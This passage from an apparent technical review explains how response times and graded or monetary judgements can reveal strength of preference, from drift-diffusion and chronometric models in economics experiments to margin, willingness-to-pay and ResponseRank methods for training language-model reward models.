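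Echenique, Fallah and Jordan prove that, for a linear rule, the expected squared error in the drift shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of choices, so four times as many choices halve the typical error. Their bound holds for any finite number of choices and does not get worse if some features hardly vary in the data.

They tested the method on real response times from 100 people, who each made about 140 choices between a smaller sum of money now and $10 later. They fitted a separate rule to each person's first 100 choices and used it to predict the rest. The average error rate was 6.3% with response times and 7.5% without. This is a modest gain of about one choice in every 80, but the rules were already based on 100 choices per person, and response times help more when data are scarce. For almost 90% of the people, including response times also raised the estimate of how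 willing they were to wait.

### What non-decision time does

Both methods need the time Ana spends deciding, but a clock records her whole response. If she takes d seconds to read the screen and press the button, the method of Echenique, Fallah and Jordan no longer finds E[Y]/E[T]. It finds

E[Y] / (E[T] + d)

which is too low for every pair, and proportionally lowest for the strongest preferences, where the decision itself is shortest.

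Sawarni and colleagues argue that a small error in d does little harm to their method, because the loss tolerates errors in the predicted times. However, it does so only if the recorded times are right. If the auxiliary model learns from recorded times that include the delay, the delay is in both T and t. It then cancels out of T − t, so the correction term doesn't remove it. The minimum is again at E[Y]/(E[T] + d), with a bias of the same order as d.

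A version of their method that predicts mean times from choices does even worse. In that version, T includes the delay but t does not, so the correction term adjusts for the delay as if t were too low. The table shows both effects for a delay of 0.3 seconds when b is 1. The last column assumes that the first estimate of the drift is exactly right.

| True drift | Mean decision time | Mean recorded time | Estimate by either method, with t learned from recorded times | Estimate by Sawarni's method, with t predicted from choices |
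|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.22 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.06 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 1.42 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.00 | −2.50 |

In the fourth column, the estimates are in the right order, but their ratios are wrong. A drift of 5 seems only 1.4 times as large as a drift of 2.5, and no estimate can exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3. In the last column, even the order is wrong, and the strongest preference appears to be for the other option.

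The study of money now or later may show signs of this problem. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan report that 95% of the response times they tried to predict fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, but the drift-diffusion model implies that at most about 83% should. The actual times therefore varied less than the fitted model implies. A delay left out of the model would have this effect, because it raises the mean time without adding spread.

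According to *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects*, non-decision time simply shifts the distribution of decision times. A constant delay doesn't change the spread, so the observer can use the spread instead of the mean. Suppose that Ana takes B over C 88% of the time and that her recorded times have a mean of 1.06 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.58. Her choices imply that bv is about 1. For that value, the model gives a standard deviation of 0.58·b², so b and v are both 1. The mean decision time is then 0.76 seconds, which leaves 0.30 seconds of non-decision time.

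Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate the boundary from the fastest responses, since a higher boundary makes very quick choices rarer. A constant delay in every response rules out very quick choices, so if they ignore it, the estimated boundary grows without limit as more data come in. Their correction estimates the delay and the boundary together. It assumes the delay is the same every time, which is more plausible when Ana chooses between two familiar dishes than between two long texts she has to read first.

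## How much do response times reveal if the model is only roughly right?

The drift-diffusion model gives exact drifts because it specifies how preference, caution and noise produce a choice. An observer who doubts the details can keep only the assumption that Ana chooses faster when her preference is stronger. This means that the chronometric function, which relates response time to strength of preference, slopes downwards. The observer need not know its exact shape.

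Alós-Ferrer and colleagues build a model of choice on this assumption. As before, random disturbances that average zero shift Ana's utilities from lunch to lunch, and she chooses whichever dish has the higher utility at the time. If its utility is higher by s, she takes c(s) seconds to choose, where c is the chronometric function. The same disturbances therefore make both her choices and her response times vary.

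### Inferring a preference under any noise

In the earlier example of lopsided noise, Ana preferred B but chose A on 60% of days. She chose quickly on the days she took B, because it was ahead by 4, and slowly on the days she took A, because it was ahead by only 1. An observer who timed her choices would therefore have reason to doubt that A was her favourite.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this doubt into a precise condition. Let P be the probability that Ana takes A, F_A(t) the share of her choices of A that take t seconds or less, and F_B(t) the same share for B. The observer can conclude that she likes A at least as much as B, whatever the distribution of the noise, if

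P·F_A(t) ≥ (1 − P)·F_B(t) for every t

The left-hand side is the share of all lunches at which she has taken A within t seconds, and the right-hand side is the same for B. The condition therefore requires that she has taken A at least as often as B at every time t. If it holds and A is strictly ahead at some t, she prefers A. Suppose she takes A at 60 lunches out of 100. With the lopsided noise, there is an early moment by which she has taken B 40 times and A not once, so the condition fails. If she instead takes each dish 30 times in the first second, the two are level at that point, and the condition can still hold even though her choices of B are faster on the whole.

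The proof has two steps. A choice of A within t seconds means that A was ahead by at least some amount s, and a choice of B within t seconds means that B was ahead by at least the same amount. If the condition holds, A is therefore ahead by s or more at least as often as B is, for every s. The second step uses the fact that the difference in utility is the average momentary gap:

u(A) − u(B) = ∫₀^∞ [P(A ahead by more than s) − P(B ahead by more than s)] ds

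The bracket is never negative, so the difference in utility can't be negative either.

The first step requires Ana to choose A as quickly as she chooses B when the gap is the same size. If the button for B is harder to reach, her preference will look weaker than it is when she chooses B, but the observer can deal with that by swapping the buttons at random.

Lopsided noise can arise naturally. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person whose attitude to risk varies from day to day chooses between $1 for certain and a 5% chance of $20. She takes the sure dollar 60% of the time, although the gamble's average utility is about 5% higher. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that she prefers the sure dollar. Using the condition instead, the observer would draw no conclusion, because her strongest momentary preferences all favour the gamble and so her quickest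 choices do too.

If the noise is symmetric, or if the drift-diffusion model is true, the preferred dish always meets this condition, given enough choices. Someone who believes in logistic noise would therefore reach the same ranking with or without it. The condition has also helped with an old dispute about lotteries. Many people prefer a safer lottery to a riskier one but switch when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor, which violates independence. Some economists have suggested that this common ratio effect is only noise. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues separated preference from noise in new experimental data and found that noise could not explain the effect.

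### Predicting choices between new pairs

If the observer assumes symmetric noise, it is enough to see Ana choose A more than half the time to conclude that she prefers A. Her response times can then also reveal which of two options she prefers when she has never chosen between them. Suppose again that she takes A over C and B over C, each 99% of the time, and has never had to choose between A and B. Her choices alone don't show which of the two she prefers.

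For each pair, the observer finds a halfway time, by which Ana has taken the better dish at half of all the lunches where she faced that pair. If P is the probability that she takes A over C, the halfway time θ satisfies

P·F_A(θ) = 1/2

With P at 0.99, θ is just above the median of her times for choosing A. At half of all lunches, A is ahead of C by more than the median gap, and she chooses A fastest at those lunches. So θ is the time she takes when the gap is at its median, which for symmetric noise is also its mean, u(A) − u(C). If θ is 0.8 seconds for A over C and 1.1 seconds for B over C, then A is further above C than B is, and she should prefer A to B. The noise may have a different spread in the two pairs, as long as the chronometric function is the same in both.

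A stronger assumption also lets the observer predict how often she will choose each option. Suppose the noise has the same distribution in every pair, as logit and probit models assume, but the observer doesn't know its shape. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that her choices and times for A against C and B against C then determine how often she would take A over B. The prediction can be read from the halfway times. A response at 1.1 seconds comes from a gap of u(B) − u(C), so she has taken A over C by then only if A was ahead of C by more than that. This happens exactly as often as A would beat B. If she has taken A within 1.1 seconds at 88% of the lunches where she faced A and C, she should therefore take A over B 88% of the time. As a check, she should have taken B within 0.8 seconds at 12% of the lunches where she faced B and C.

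Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, tested this with data from John Clithero's 2018 snack experiment. They report that the condition for arbitrary noise settled slightly more than 60% of the cases in which people's choices varied. To predict choices between new pairs, they used only the choices that 31 people made between each of 17 snacks and one reference snack. Halfway times, together with transitivity, correctly predicted about 80% of the choices between the other snacks, compared with about 74% for a conventional logit model.

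The gain looks less impressive in the cases that depend on times alone, where someone liked both snacks better than the reference snack, or both less. Only about 65% of those predictions were right. Accuracy rose towards 100% as the difference between the halfway times grew. Benkert and colleagues infer from this that the chronometric function differs somewhat between pairs, which makes small differences in time unreliable. Another possible explanation is that a large difference in time should mean a stronger preference, which is easier to predict anyway. But accuracy hardly rose with the difference in time among the pairs that transitivity could rank without times, which favours the first explanation.

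### What an unknown chronometric function leaves open

All these results arise because the observer does not know how large a gap in strength each response time represents. The observer sees how often Ana chooses A within t seconds, which is the probability that A is ahead by at least the gap at which she takes t seconds to choose. The chronometric function turns strengths into times by an unknown rule, just as the reporting function turns strengths into ratings. The observer can recover the whole distribution of strengths only by knowing the chronometric function.

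Benkert and colleagues prove a general theorem about what the observer can learn without knowing the true chronometric function. The observer picks any admissible function and calculates the strengths of preference as if it were correct. If a property of those strengths survives every rescaling that leads from the chosen function to another admissible one, it must also hold for the true strengths. Benkert and colleagues then say that the data detect the property.

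Suppose Ana always chooses A over B, taking 0.5, 1.25 or 2.5 seconds equally often. She also always chooses B over C, taking exactly 1 second each time. The table converts these times into strengths of preference using three rules. Under all three, a faster choice means a stronger preference.

| Strength for a time of t seconds | Strengths for A over B | Mean | Median | Strength for B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
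| 1/√t | 1.41, 0.89, 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 1/t | 2, 0.80, 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1/t² | 4, 0.64, 0.16 | 1.60 | 0.64 | 1 |

The median is lower for A over B under every rule, just as medians of ratings keep their order under rescaling. So the data determine the ranking of the medians, but not the ranking of the means, which is different in the first row. A rule that stretches the strongest preferences, such as the third, gives more weight to her one very fast response.

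One pair has at least as high an average strength as another under every common rule if, by every moment, Ana has taken the better dish of the first pair at least as often as the better dish of the second, and the worse dish no more often. The next table shows what the observer needs to assume for each kind of conclusion.

| Conclusion | What the observer must assume about the chronometric function |
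|---|---|
| Ana prefers one dish to another, by the condition for arbitrary noise | It is the same for both dishes |
| One pair has a higher median strength than another | It is the same for both pairs |
| One pair has a higher mean strength, when it is ahead throughout | It is the same for both pairs |
| One pair has a higher mean strength, in other cases | Usually its exact shape, apart from the unit |
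| One mean strength is a certain multiple of another | Its exact shape, apart from the unit |

The last row matters most for measuring strength of preference. Suppose the noise is symmetric and Ana's halfway time is 0.7 seconds for A over B and 0.9 seconds for B over C. The gap between A and B is then larger than the gap between B and C, which rules out utilities of 10, 9 and 0. But utilities of 10, 4 and 0 fit, and so do 10, 1 and 0, so the first gap could be 1.5 times the second or 9 times, depending on the chronometric function. The drift-diffusion model yields a ratio only because it specifies the exact shape of that function.

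With a long enough menu, the order of the gaps would be enough. The observer could look for a dish between A and C with the same halfway time against each, treat it as their midpoint, and continue as in Suppes and Winet's construction. Ana would not have to judge any gaps herself. In practice, each comparison would take many lunches. Finer steps would also mean weaker preferences between neighbouring dishes, and her times barely change with strength when preferences are weak.

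Researchers can still use the order alone to answer some questions that they can't answer with ratings. For example, reported happiness rises more slowly at higher incomes, but that may only reflect how people use the scale. Benkert and colleagues used a survey in which 3,743 people said whether they were rather happy or rather unhappy, and compared the middle income group with a mixture of the low and high groups. The response times were consistent with happiness itself rising more slowly, and the researchers rejected the opposite pattern. This assumes that the relationship between strength and response time is the same in all income groups, which nobody can check from the response times alone.

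### How closely times follow preferences

*Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) tested whether the link between response times and strength of preference is tight enough to be useful for individuals. In one experiment, 61 people first decided whether to accept a coin toss that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. Someone who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains would be indifferent, since 1.6 × 7.5 = 12. The 44 people who refused should weigh losses more heavily than that, and those who refused fastest should weigh them most heavily. Konovalov and Krajbich compared their times on this decision with estimates of loss aversion from all 30 of their choices. The rank correlation was 0.43. Among the 17 who accepted, it was 0.41 in the expected direction, but with so few people it was not statistically significant.

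They found the same pattern in choices about risk, about money now or later, and about sharing money with a stranger. For each kind of choice, they took a few questions that most people answered the same way and kept only the people who gave that answer. Their identical answers could not be used to distinguish them, but their median response times had rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.84 with estimates of their preferences from the full set of choices. Each group had only 19 to 26 people.

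Konovalov and Krajbich estimated preferences from response times alone. They took the slowest 10% of each person's responses, calculated for each of those questions how loss averse (or impatient, or generous) someone would have to be to be indifferent between the options, and averaged the results. This works because very slow responses usually mean near-indifference, whereas quick ones can occur at any strength of preference. The estimates correlated with those from choices at 0.44 to 0.71. Fitting a drift-diffusion model to the times, with the same boundary for everyone, gave correlations of only 0.36 to 0.57. Even a correlation of 0.71 leaves half the variation between people unexplained, so times alone are a rough substitute for choices.

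Slow choices were also less stable. When people faced the same question about risk twice, the median time was 2.36 seconds for first choices that they later reversed and 1.4 seconds for those they repeated. For choices between money now and money later, the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. The difference remained after Konovalov and Krajbich adjusted for the estimated gap in value, which supports the idea that the gap at the moment of choice matters as well as the average gap.

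People who hesitate should also be easier to sway. Benkert and colleagues tested this with 1,200 people's answers to two versions of a question about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. The first version asked whether it is acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead. Far fewer people say yes to the second version, which involves pushing someone onto the tracks. The researchers used the number of slow yeses in the first version to predict which of two groups would change more in the second. They could make a prediction for seven of nine pairs of groups, and all seven were right.

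Studies like these can be circular. If researchers estimate utilities from a set of choices and then compare the same choices with the estimated utility gaps, the choices will appear to become more consistent as the gap grows, because the model assumes that they do. A simulation of 93 people choosing at random produced a smooth curve of this kind. The curve disappeared when half of the choices were used to estimate the utilities and the other half to test for the pattern.

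An experiment on risky choice used this split with 93 students, who each decided 170 times whether to pay 10 cents to bet on a card. Utilities estimated from the odd-numbered bets predicted behaviour in the even-numbered ones, and vice versa. The students went against their estimated preferences about half the time when betting and passing had nearly the same expected utility, and almost never when the difference was very large. They also took longest when the expected utilities were close. Response times weren't related in this way to differences in expected money, so weak preferences, rather than small differences in money, seem to have slowed the students. But they were also slower when the numbers on two of the cards were close together, even though how close they were didn't affect the chances of winning. Part of the response time therefore reflected how hard the cards were to compare.

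### Testing the drift-diffusion model itself

Since the exact shape is what yields ratios, it would help to know when the drift-diffusion model is right. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the drift-diffusion model*, provide a test that allows the boundary to change while a person is deciding. Let p(t) be the probability that Ana takes B over C when she chooses at time t. If the model is true and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the boundary at that time must be

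b(t) = ln[p(t) / (1 − p(t))] / (2v)

where v is the drift. If her quick choices favour B 88% of the time and her slow ones only 73%, the log-odds fall from 2 to 1, so her boundary has halved. With a constant boundary, quick and slow choices would be equally consistent. The drift also has a formula:

v = √(Ī / (2·T̄))

Here T̄ is her mean decision time, and Ī is the average of (2p(t) − 1)·ln[p(t)/(1 − p(t))] over all her choices. If the drift is not zero, these are the only values that could fit her data.

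The test calculates the drift and the boundary, simulates the decision times they imply, and compares these with Ana's actual times. For several pairs, the model also requires the same boundary in each pair and drifts that add up across pairs. Fudenberg and colleagues tried the test only on simulated data, with 1,000 choices in most cases. When 1,000 choices came from a drift-diffusion model with a constant boundary, a test meant to reject the true model 5% of the time rejected it between 4% and 11% of the time. With only 250 choices, the rejection rate reached 17% for the most flexible version of the test. When the true boundary fell during the decision, the test rejected the model 9% of the time if the boundary's slope could change twice, 14% if the slope had to be steady, and always if the boundary had to be constant. They also generated data from a rival model in which the decision could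 end at any moment with equal probability. The test always rejected the drift-diffusion model if the boundary had to be constant, but only 28% of the time if its slope could change twice. An observer who allows the boundary to change may therefore fail to notice that the model is wrong, even after Ana has faced the same pair 1,000 times.

Results on real choices are mixed. Hellmann and Pachur (2026), in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, fitted the model to 14 datasets with 1,388 participants and about 199,000 choices, using cumulative prospect theory to determine the drift. The fit was satisfactory when people chose between two lotteries that each had several possible prizes, but rather poor when they accepted or rejected an offer or chose between simple lotteries. The datasets also differed considerably in how closely stronger preferences went with faster choices.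 That is a problem for the weaker assumption too, so an observer should check whether Ana is slowest on the pairs she splits most evenly. Even where the model fitted the times badly, its estimates of preferences were close to those from a model of choices alone. A poor fit to the times therefore need not distort the estimates, but the times then add little that an observer can trust.

### Other reasons for a slow or a fast choice

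Reading time is the most obvious confound. If the menu describes A in a paragraph and B in a word, Ana will be slow whenever A is on offer, even when the alternative is a dish she never eats. The observer could show her both descriptions before starting the clock, but she may then decide before it starts. The observer could instead time her on a factual question about the same text, such as which dish contains fish, and use that time as a baseline.

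A baseline from an unrelated question, such as marital status, corrects for less. Benkert and colleagues treat a response time as the chronometric function multiplied by the person's general speed and by random noise. Dividing by the time for the unrelated question removes the general speed, but not the extra time that a particular dish requires. If dishes are likely to differ in this way, the observer can rank two gaps only when their halfway times differ by more than reading time could explain. The random noise also remains and weakens the conclusions. If one pair is ahead throughout in true strength, it should also be ahead throughout in the noisy times. The reverse does not follow, so noisy times can count against such a ranking but cannot prove it.

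Inattention can make Ana too fast or too slow. If she taps without looking, her quickest choices will be close to random, when they should be at least as consistent as the rest. *Response time models separate single- and dual-process accounts of memory-based decisions* excludes responses faster than 200 milliseconds, which made up 1.4% of trials. A few questions with an obvious answer, such as the same dish at two prices, would catch careless taps slower than that cutoff. If she stops to answer a message, one response time will be very long, which affects the mean much more than the median. Her attention may also favour one dish. *Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice* describes attention to the options as a central influence on the drift, so a dish with a large photograph could look more strongly preferred than it is. Giving all dishes the same layout and randomising their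 positions would reduce this effect.

Caution can change as a session goes on. People usually speed up with practice, so pairs that come late will seem to involve stronger preferences. Konovalov and Krajbich left one experiment out of their estimates from times alone because its questions became harder as people became faster. The observer can detect such a change by giving Ana the same pair early and late. If she is faster but less consistent the second time, her caution has probably fallen. A random order keeps the change from favouring any one pair, and the observer can also include the trial number in the analysis. Caution can also fall within a single decision. The model in *Different Brain Regions Support Deliberation during Food Choice* represents this with a boundary that stays level for a while and then drops.

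Deliberate delay is the hardest problem to correct. If Ana knows that the canteen charges more for dishes she chooses quickly, she has a reason to wait before pressing the button. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that customers might hide their preferences in this way, but they offer no remedy. Repeating the choice would give some sign of it, because people who choose slowly because they are nearly indifferent often change their minds, while someone pretending to hesitate would keep making the same slow choice. However, someone who thinks carefully about a clear preference could do the same. A time limit would leave less room for delay, and the link between strength of preference and speed was still clear in the experiment on money now or later, where people had only three seconds. It is safer to make sure that Ana gains nothing by waiting, since a single slow choice looks the same whether she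 is undecided or pretending to be.

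## What happens when these data are collected to train AI models?

Developers of language models collect large numbers of preferences, but they rarely ask anyone to choose between the same two answers twice. Suppose that Ana takes a job as an annotator, someone who judges a model's answers. She reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer. The developer fits a reward model to many such choices by adjusting its scores to reduce the average of

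−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. This quantity, called the loss, is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.13 if the chosen answer is ahead by 2. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

If the reward model were fitted to only one of Ana's choices, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the scores grew, so no finite gap would fit best. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, explain that a neural network tends to give similar answers similar scores, which keeps the gaps finite. The sizes of the gaps therefore depend on the network as well as on Ana's preferences.

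The strength of a preference matters when training improves some answers and worsens others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a serious medical error on one prompt, while Model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, Model A is much better. Ordinary training involves such trade-offs too. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test comparisons through a training run, and the loss on 27 of them was higher at the end than at the start.

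Developers could ask Ana to score each answer instead, but people often compare more reliably than they score. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven online tasks with 100 people each. Some people gave a number for every item, and others said which item in a pair had the higher number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons. In all seven tasks, the direct comparisons contained fewer errors and took less time. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for those derived from numbers. For advertising taglines, the task closest to stating a preference, people disagreed with one another at nearly the same rate with both methods, 29% and 31% respectively. A comparison also carries less information than a number, so Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons only when they are sufficiently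 less noisy.

### Margins and weights from ratings

A compromise is to ask Ana which answer is better and then how much better it is. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta did this for its language model of that name. Annotators graded each preference on four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta then subtracted a margin m from the score gap, with a larger m for a stronger preference:

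−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Lambert illustrates this with two answers rated 5 and 2, which gives a margin of 3. If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other, the loss is 1.31 with the margin and 0.13 without it, so the margin makes training push the two scores further apart.

Meta found that the margin made its reward model for helpfulness more accurate, especially when the two answers clearly differed. A year later it dropped the margin. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvement had shrunk as the amount of data grew. One possible reason is that a larger dataset contains more comparisons between similar answers, from which the reward model can learn something about the gaps without the margin.

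Other developers have used the grades differently. The team behind the HelpSteer2 dataset multiplied the loss by a weight, which has the same effect as repeating a comparison several times. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses this method and cites an earlier finding that it works better than either the plain loss or the margin. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes INF-ORM, a project in which an AI model judged the size of each preference and the weights were more extreme. Another method assigns the choice a target probability instead of treating it as certain. The table gives typical numbers for each method, starting with the strongest grade.

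| Use of the grade | Typical numbers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the loss | 3, 2, 1 | One strong preference counts as much as three weak ones |
| Multiply the loss, with an AI model as judge | 10, 3, 1 | One strong preference counts as much as ten weak ones |
| Set a target probability | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | Training aims for score gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6 |

In each case the developer makes up the numbers. Nothing Ana said implies that "significantly better" is worth three times as much as "slightly better", or ten times. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that none of these methods models how people choose a grade. It recommends ordinal regression, which estimates from the data how large a gap has to be before annotators move up to the next grade. This replaces the made-up numbers with an assumption about noise. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*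 (2025) instead sets the margins using preferences over preferences, which are much like the comparisons of gaps in difference measurement.

No method has become standard. According to the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book, the most common practice is still to discard the strength and keep only which answer was preferred.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that relies only on ordinal comparisons between answers can always select the model the developer likes best.

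The proof uses two models and two prompts. Suppose Model 1 gives the better medical answer and Model 2 writes the better poem. One developer prefers Model 1 because they care more about the medical answer, and another prefers Model 2 because they care more about the poem. Both agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they produce identical comparisons. However many of these comparisons are collected, an algorithm that uses only them must select the same model for both developers, and it will be wrong for one of them.

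Lotteries between answers to the same prompt would not help either, because the two developers could agree on all of those too. These lotteries set one scale for the medical answers and another for the poems, but the developer needs a common unit for both. The two scales don't need a common zero, since adding 10 to every poem's score would leave the ranking of the models unchanged.

The theorem assumes that comparisons are free of noise. If Ana's choices were noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes, with the same spread for every prompt, their frequencies would provide the common unit. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that this works in practice. People would nearly always choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The two frequencies would be almost the same, although the second difference matters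 far more. The frequencies here measure how easily people can see which answer is better, which need not match how much they care about the difference.

Their remedy is to ask for willingness to pay. Five annotators looked at more than 25,000 pairs of answers and stated how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. This took them roughly 6–10% longer than simply choosing. In one pair the worse answer was nothing but an error code, and the stated value was 6.34. In another pair both answers were accurate and the better one was just more informative and formal, and the value was 0.13. The reward model then learns to match the stated amounts, by minimising the average of

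(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

where w is the amount.

For this to measure strength of preference, the annotators must value every extra dollar equally. They must also be willing to pay the amounts they state, though none of them actually paid anything.

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the amounts contain information that comparisons lack. They trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone, then used each to predict amounts that neither had seen. The mean squared error was 56% lower for the model trained on amounts. This shows that annotators state amounts regularly enough for a model to learn the pattern. It is much weaker evidence that the amounts are correct, because the test data were more judgements of the same kind. If annotators systematically overstated the value of polite answers, a model that learned to do the same would score better. The size of the improvement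 also depends on units, since a model trained on choices measures gaps in units of noise rather than money.

They also point out that the amounts do not follow a logistic distribution, and take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This seems mistaken, because the model's logistic assumption is about the noise when someone chooses between two given answers, not about how the gaps vary from one pair of answers to another.

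A smaller experiment used a more independent benchmark. Annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts, giving both a choice and an amount for each prompt. They then said which model they preferred overall. A method that used the amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and a method that used only the choices did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The method that used amounts gave an acceptable answer in 44 of these, and the other method did so in 16, with ties counting as acceptable for both. This supports the use of amounts more directly, although people who have just given three amounts may simply add them up when they choose a model.

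Whitfill and Slocum also trained language models on the two kinds of data. The model trained on amounts favoured the better answer in 51.6% of test comparisons, about as often as the other model (51.1%). When they weighted each comparison by its stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On differences of style, the model trained on amounts did worse, with 55.6% against 66.7%. So training on amounts seems to have prioritised large improvements over small ones, as intended. On Arena-Hard, a separate test that counts wins against the language model GPT-4, the model trained on amounts won 5.9% of the time and the other model 3.8%.

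All of this is about finding the best model for one developer, and Whitfill and Slocum say they do not try to combine different people's preferences. But their data come from five people, and they divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation to make the amounts comparable across people.

### Ranking one annotator's choices by strength

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, uses only the ranking of an annotator's preferences by strength, which it can estimate from response times. It doesn't need amounts of money or numbers chosen by the developer.

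1. The developer groups the comparisons by annotator, so that a fast reader does not seem to have stronger preferences than a slow one. The developer can also group them by the length of the texts.
2. Within each group, the developer ranks the comparisons from the fastest choice to the slowest, on the assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences.
3. The developer adds an artificial item with a strength of zero at the bottom of the ranking.
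4. Training adjusts the scores to make the whole ranking as likely as possible.

The Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two items, gives the probability of a ranking. It fills the ranking from the top, and at each place an item's chance of coming next is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the remaining items, where s is an item's score gap between the chosen and the rejected answer.

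Suppose that Ana makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds, and that the reward model currently gives them score gaps of 1.7 and 0.5. The probability of the correct ranking is

[e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1)] · [e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1)] = 0.67 · 0.62 = 0.42

and the loss is −ln 0.42, or 0.87. The 1 in each denominator is the artificial item, since e^0 = 1. The next table shows what happens if the reward model gives the larger gap to the slower choice.

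| Gap for the fast choice | Gap for the slow choice | Bradley–Terry loss | ResponseRank loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.64 | 1.76 |

The Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both rows because the gaps favor the chosen answers in both. The ResponseRank loss doubles when the gaps are in the wrong order. The artificial item keeps the gaps positive, so the reward model still learns which answer Ana chose. If a group contains only one comparison, the two losses are identical, so the developer can mix comparisons of known and unknown strength.

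Kaufmann and colleagues first tried the method on simulated choices and times from five groups of comparisons, each with its own typical speed. ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match the Bradley–Terry model trained on all of it. It also estimated the sizes of the gaps better. When the drift-diffusion model generated the data, the correlation between true and estimated gaps was 0.56 for ResponseRank and 0.50 for the Bradley–Terry model. When choices followed the Bradley–Terry model and times came from a separate formula, the correlation was 0.68 for ResponseRank and 0.53 for the Bradley–Terry model. When ResponseRank used a single ranking across all five groups, its correlation in the drift-diffusion data fell to 0.33, so using times without allowing for differences in speed was worse than ignoring them, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

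In all these simulations, stronger preferences produced faster choices. For a test on real data, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared answers from language models. Four people judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear, and the dataset records how long they took. The researchers trained reward models on one randomly chosen judgement per pair and ranked the comparisons in several ways. The table shows the results on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

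| Source of the strength ranking | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry model) | 52.6 | ±1.0 |
| Random order | 47.7 | ±1.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 | ±2.0 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | ±1.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 | ±0.9 |

Response times did no better than a random order, and both did worse than using no ranking at all. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from MultiPref itself was also nearly the same, at 72.4% with response times and 72.2% with a random order. This may be because the times were a poor measure of strength of preference. If agreement among annotators indicates strength, faster choices should go with more agreement, but for the typical annotator the correlation between time and agreement was only −0.08. The correlation between time and the length of the texts was 0.47. The recorded time also included grading the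 strength, rating several aspects of the answers and writing a justification, so the decision itself took up only a small part of it.

This means that a developer cannot expect much from response times that an annotation platform happens to have logged. It does not contradict the experiments on snacks or gambles, where each response time covered one simple choice. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that times may be more useful when annotators only have to make a quick choice between two answers.

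Stated strength did better than response times, but its advantage over the Bradley–Terry model was not statistically significant. With only two grades, the method can rank a slight preference below a clear one but can't rank two clear preferences against each other. Because there were more slight preferences than clear ones, a third of the comparisons could not be paired and provided no information about strength.

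Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped. Kaufmann and colleagues calculate it by adding up the votes for one answer, with a clear preference counting as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, then subtracting the votes for the other answer and dividing by four, the number of annotators. If three people clearly prefer one answer and the fourth slightly prefers the other, the result is (3 − 0.5)/4, or 0.625. With this signal, ResponseRank matched the final score of the Bradley–Terry model using about 30% fewer pairs of answers. But each pair required four judgements, while the Bradley–Terry model used one, so the method did not save annotators any work. Agreement also differs from the strength of one person's preference. Four people who all slightly prefer the same answer score 0.5, which is less than the divided group above. And if an annotator cares a great deal about a point on which people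 disagree, the agreement score will be low even though her preference is strong.

### How far one person's ratings vary

Stated strengths may perform poorly because people do not state them consistently. Most preference datasets can't be used to check this, since people weren't asked to rate the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found two that can. In PRISM, people rated language models' answers on a 100-point scale, and some happened to rate the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, and some of the prompts differed almost only in wording.

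The PluriHarms results are easier to interpret. When a person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

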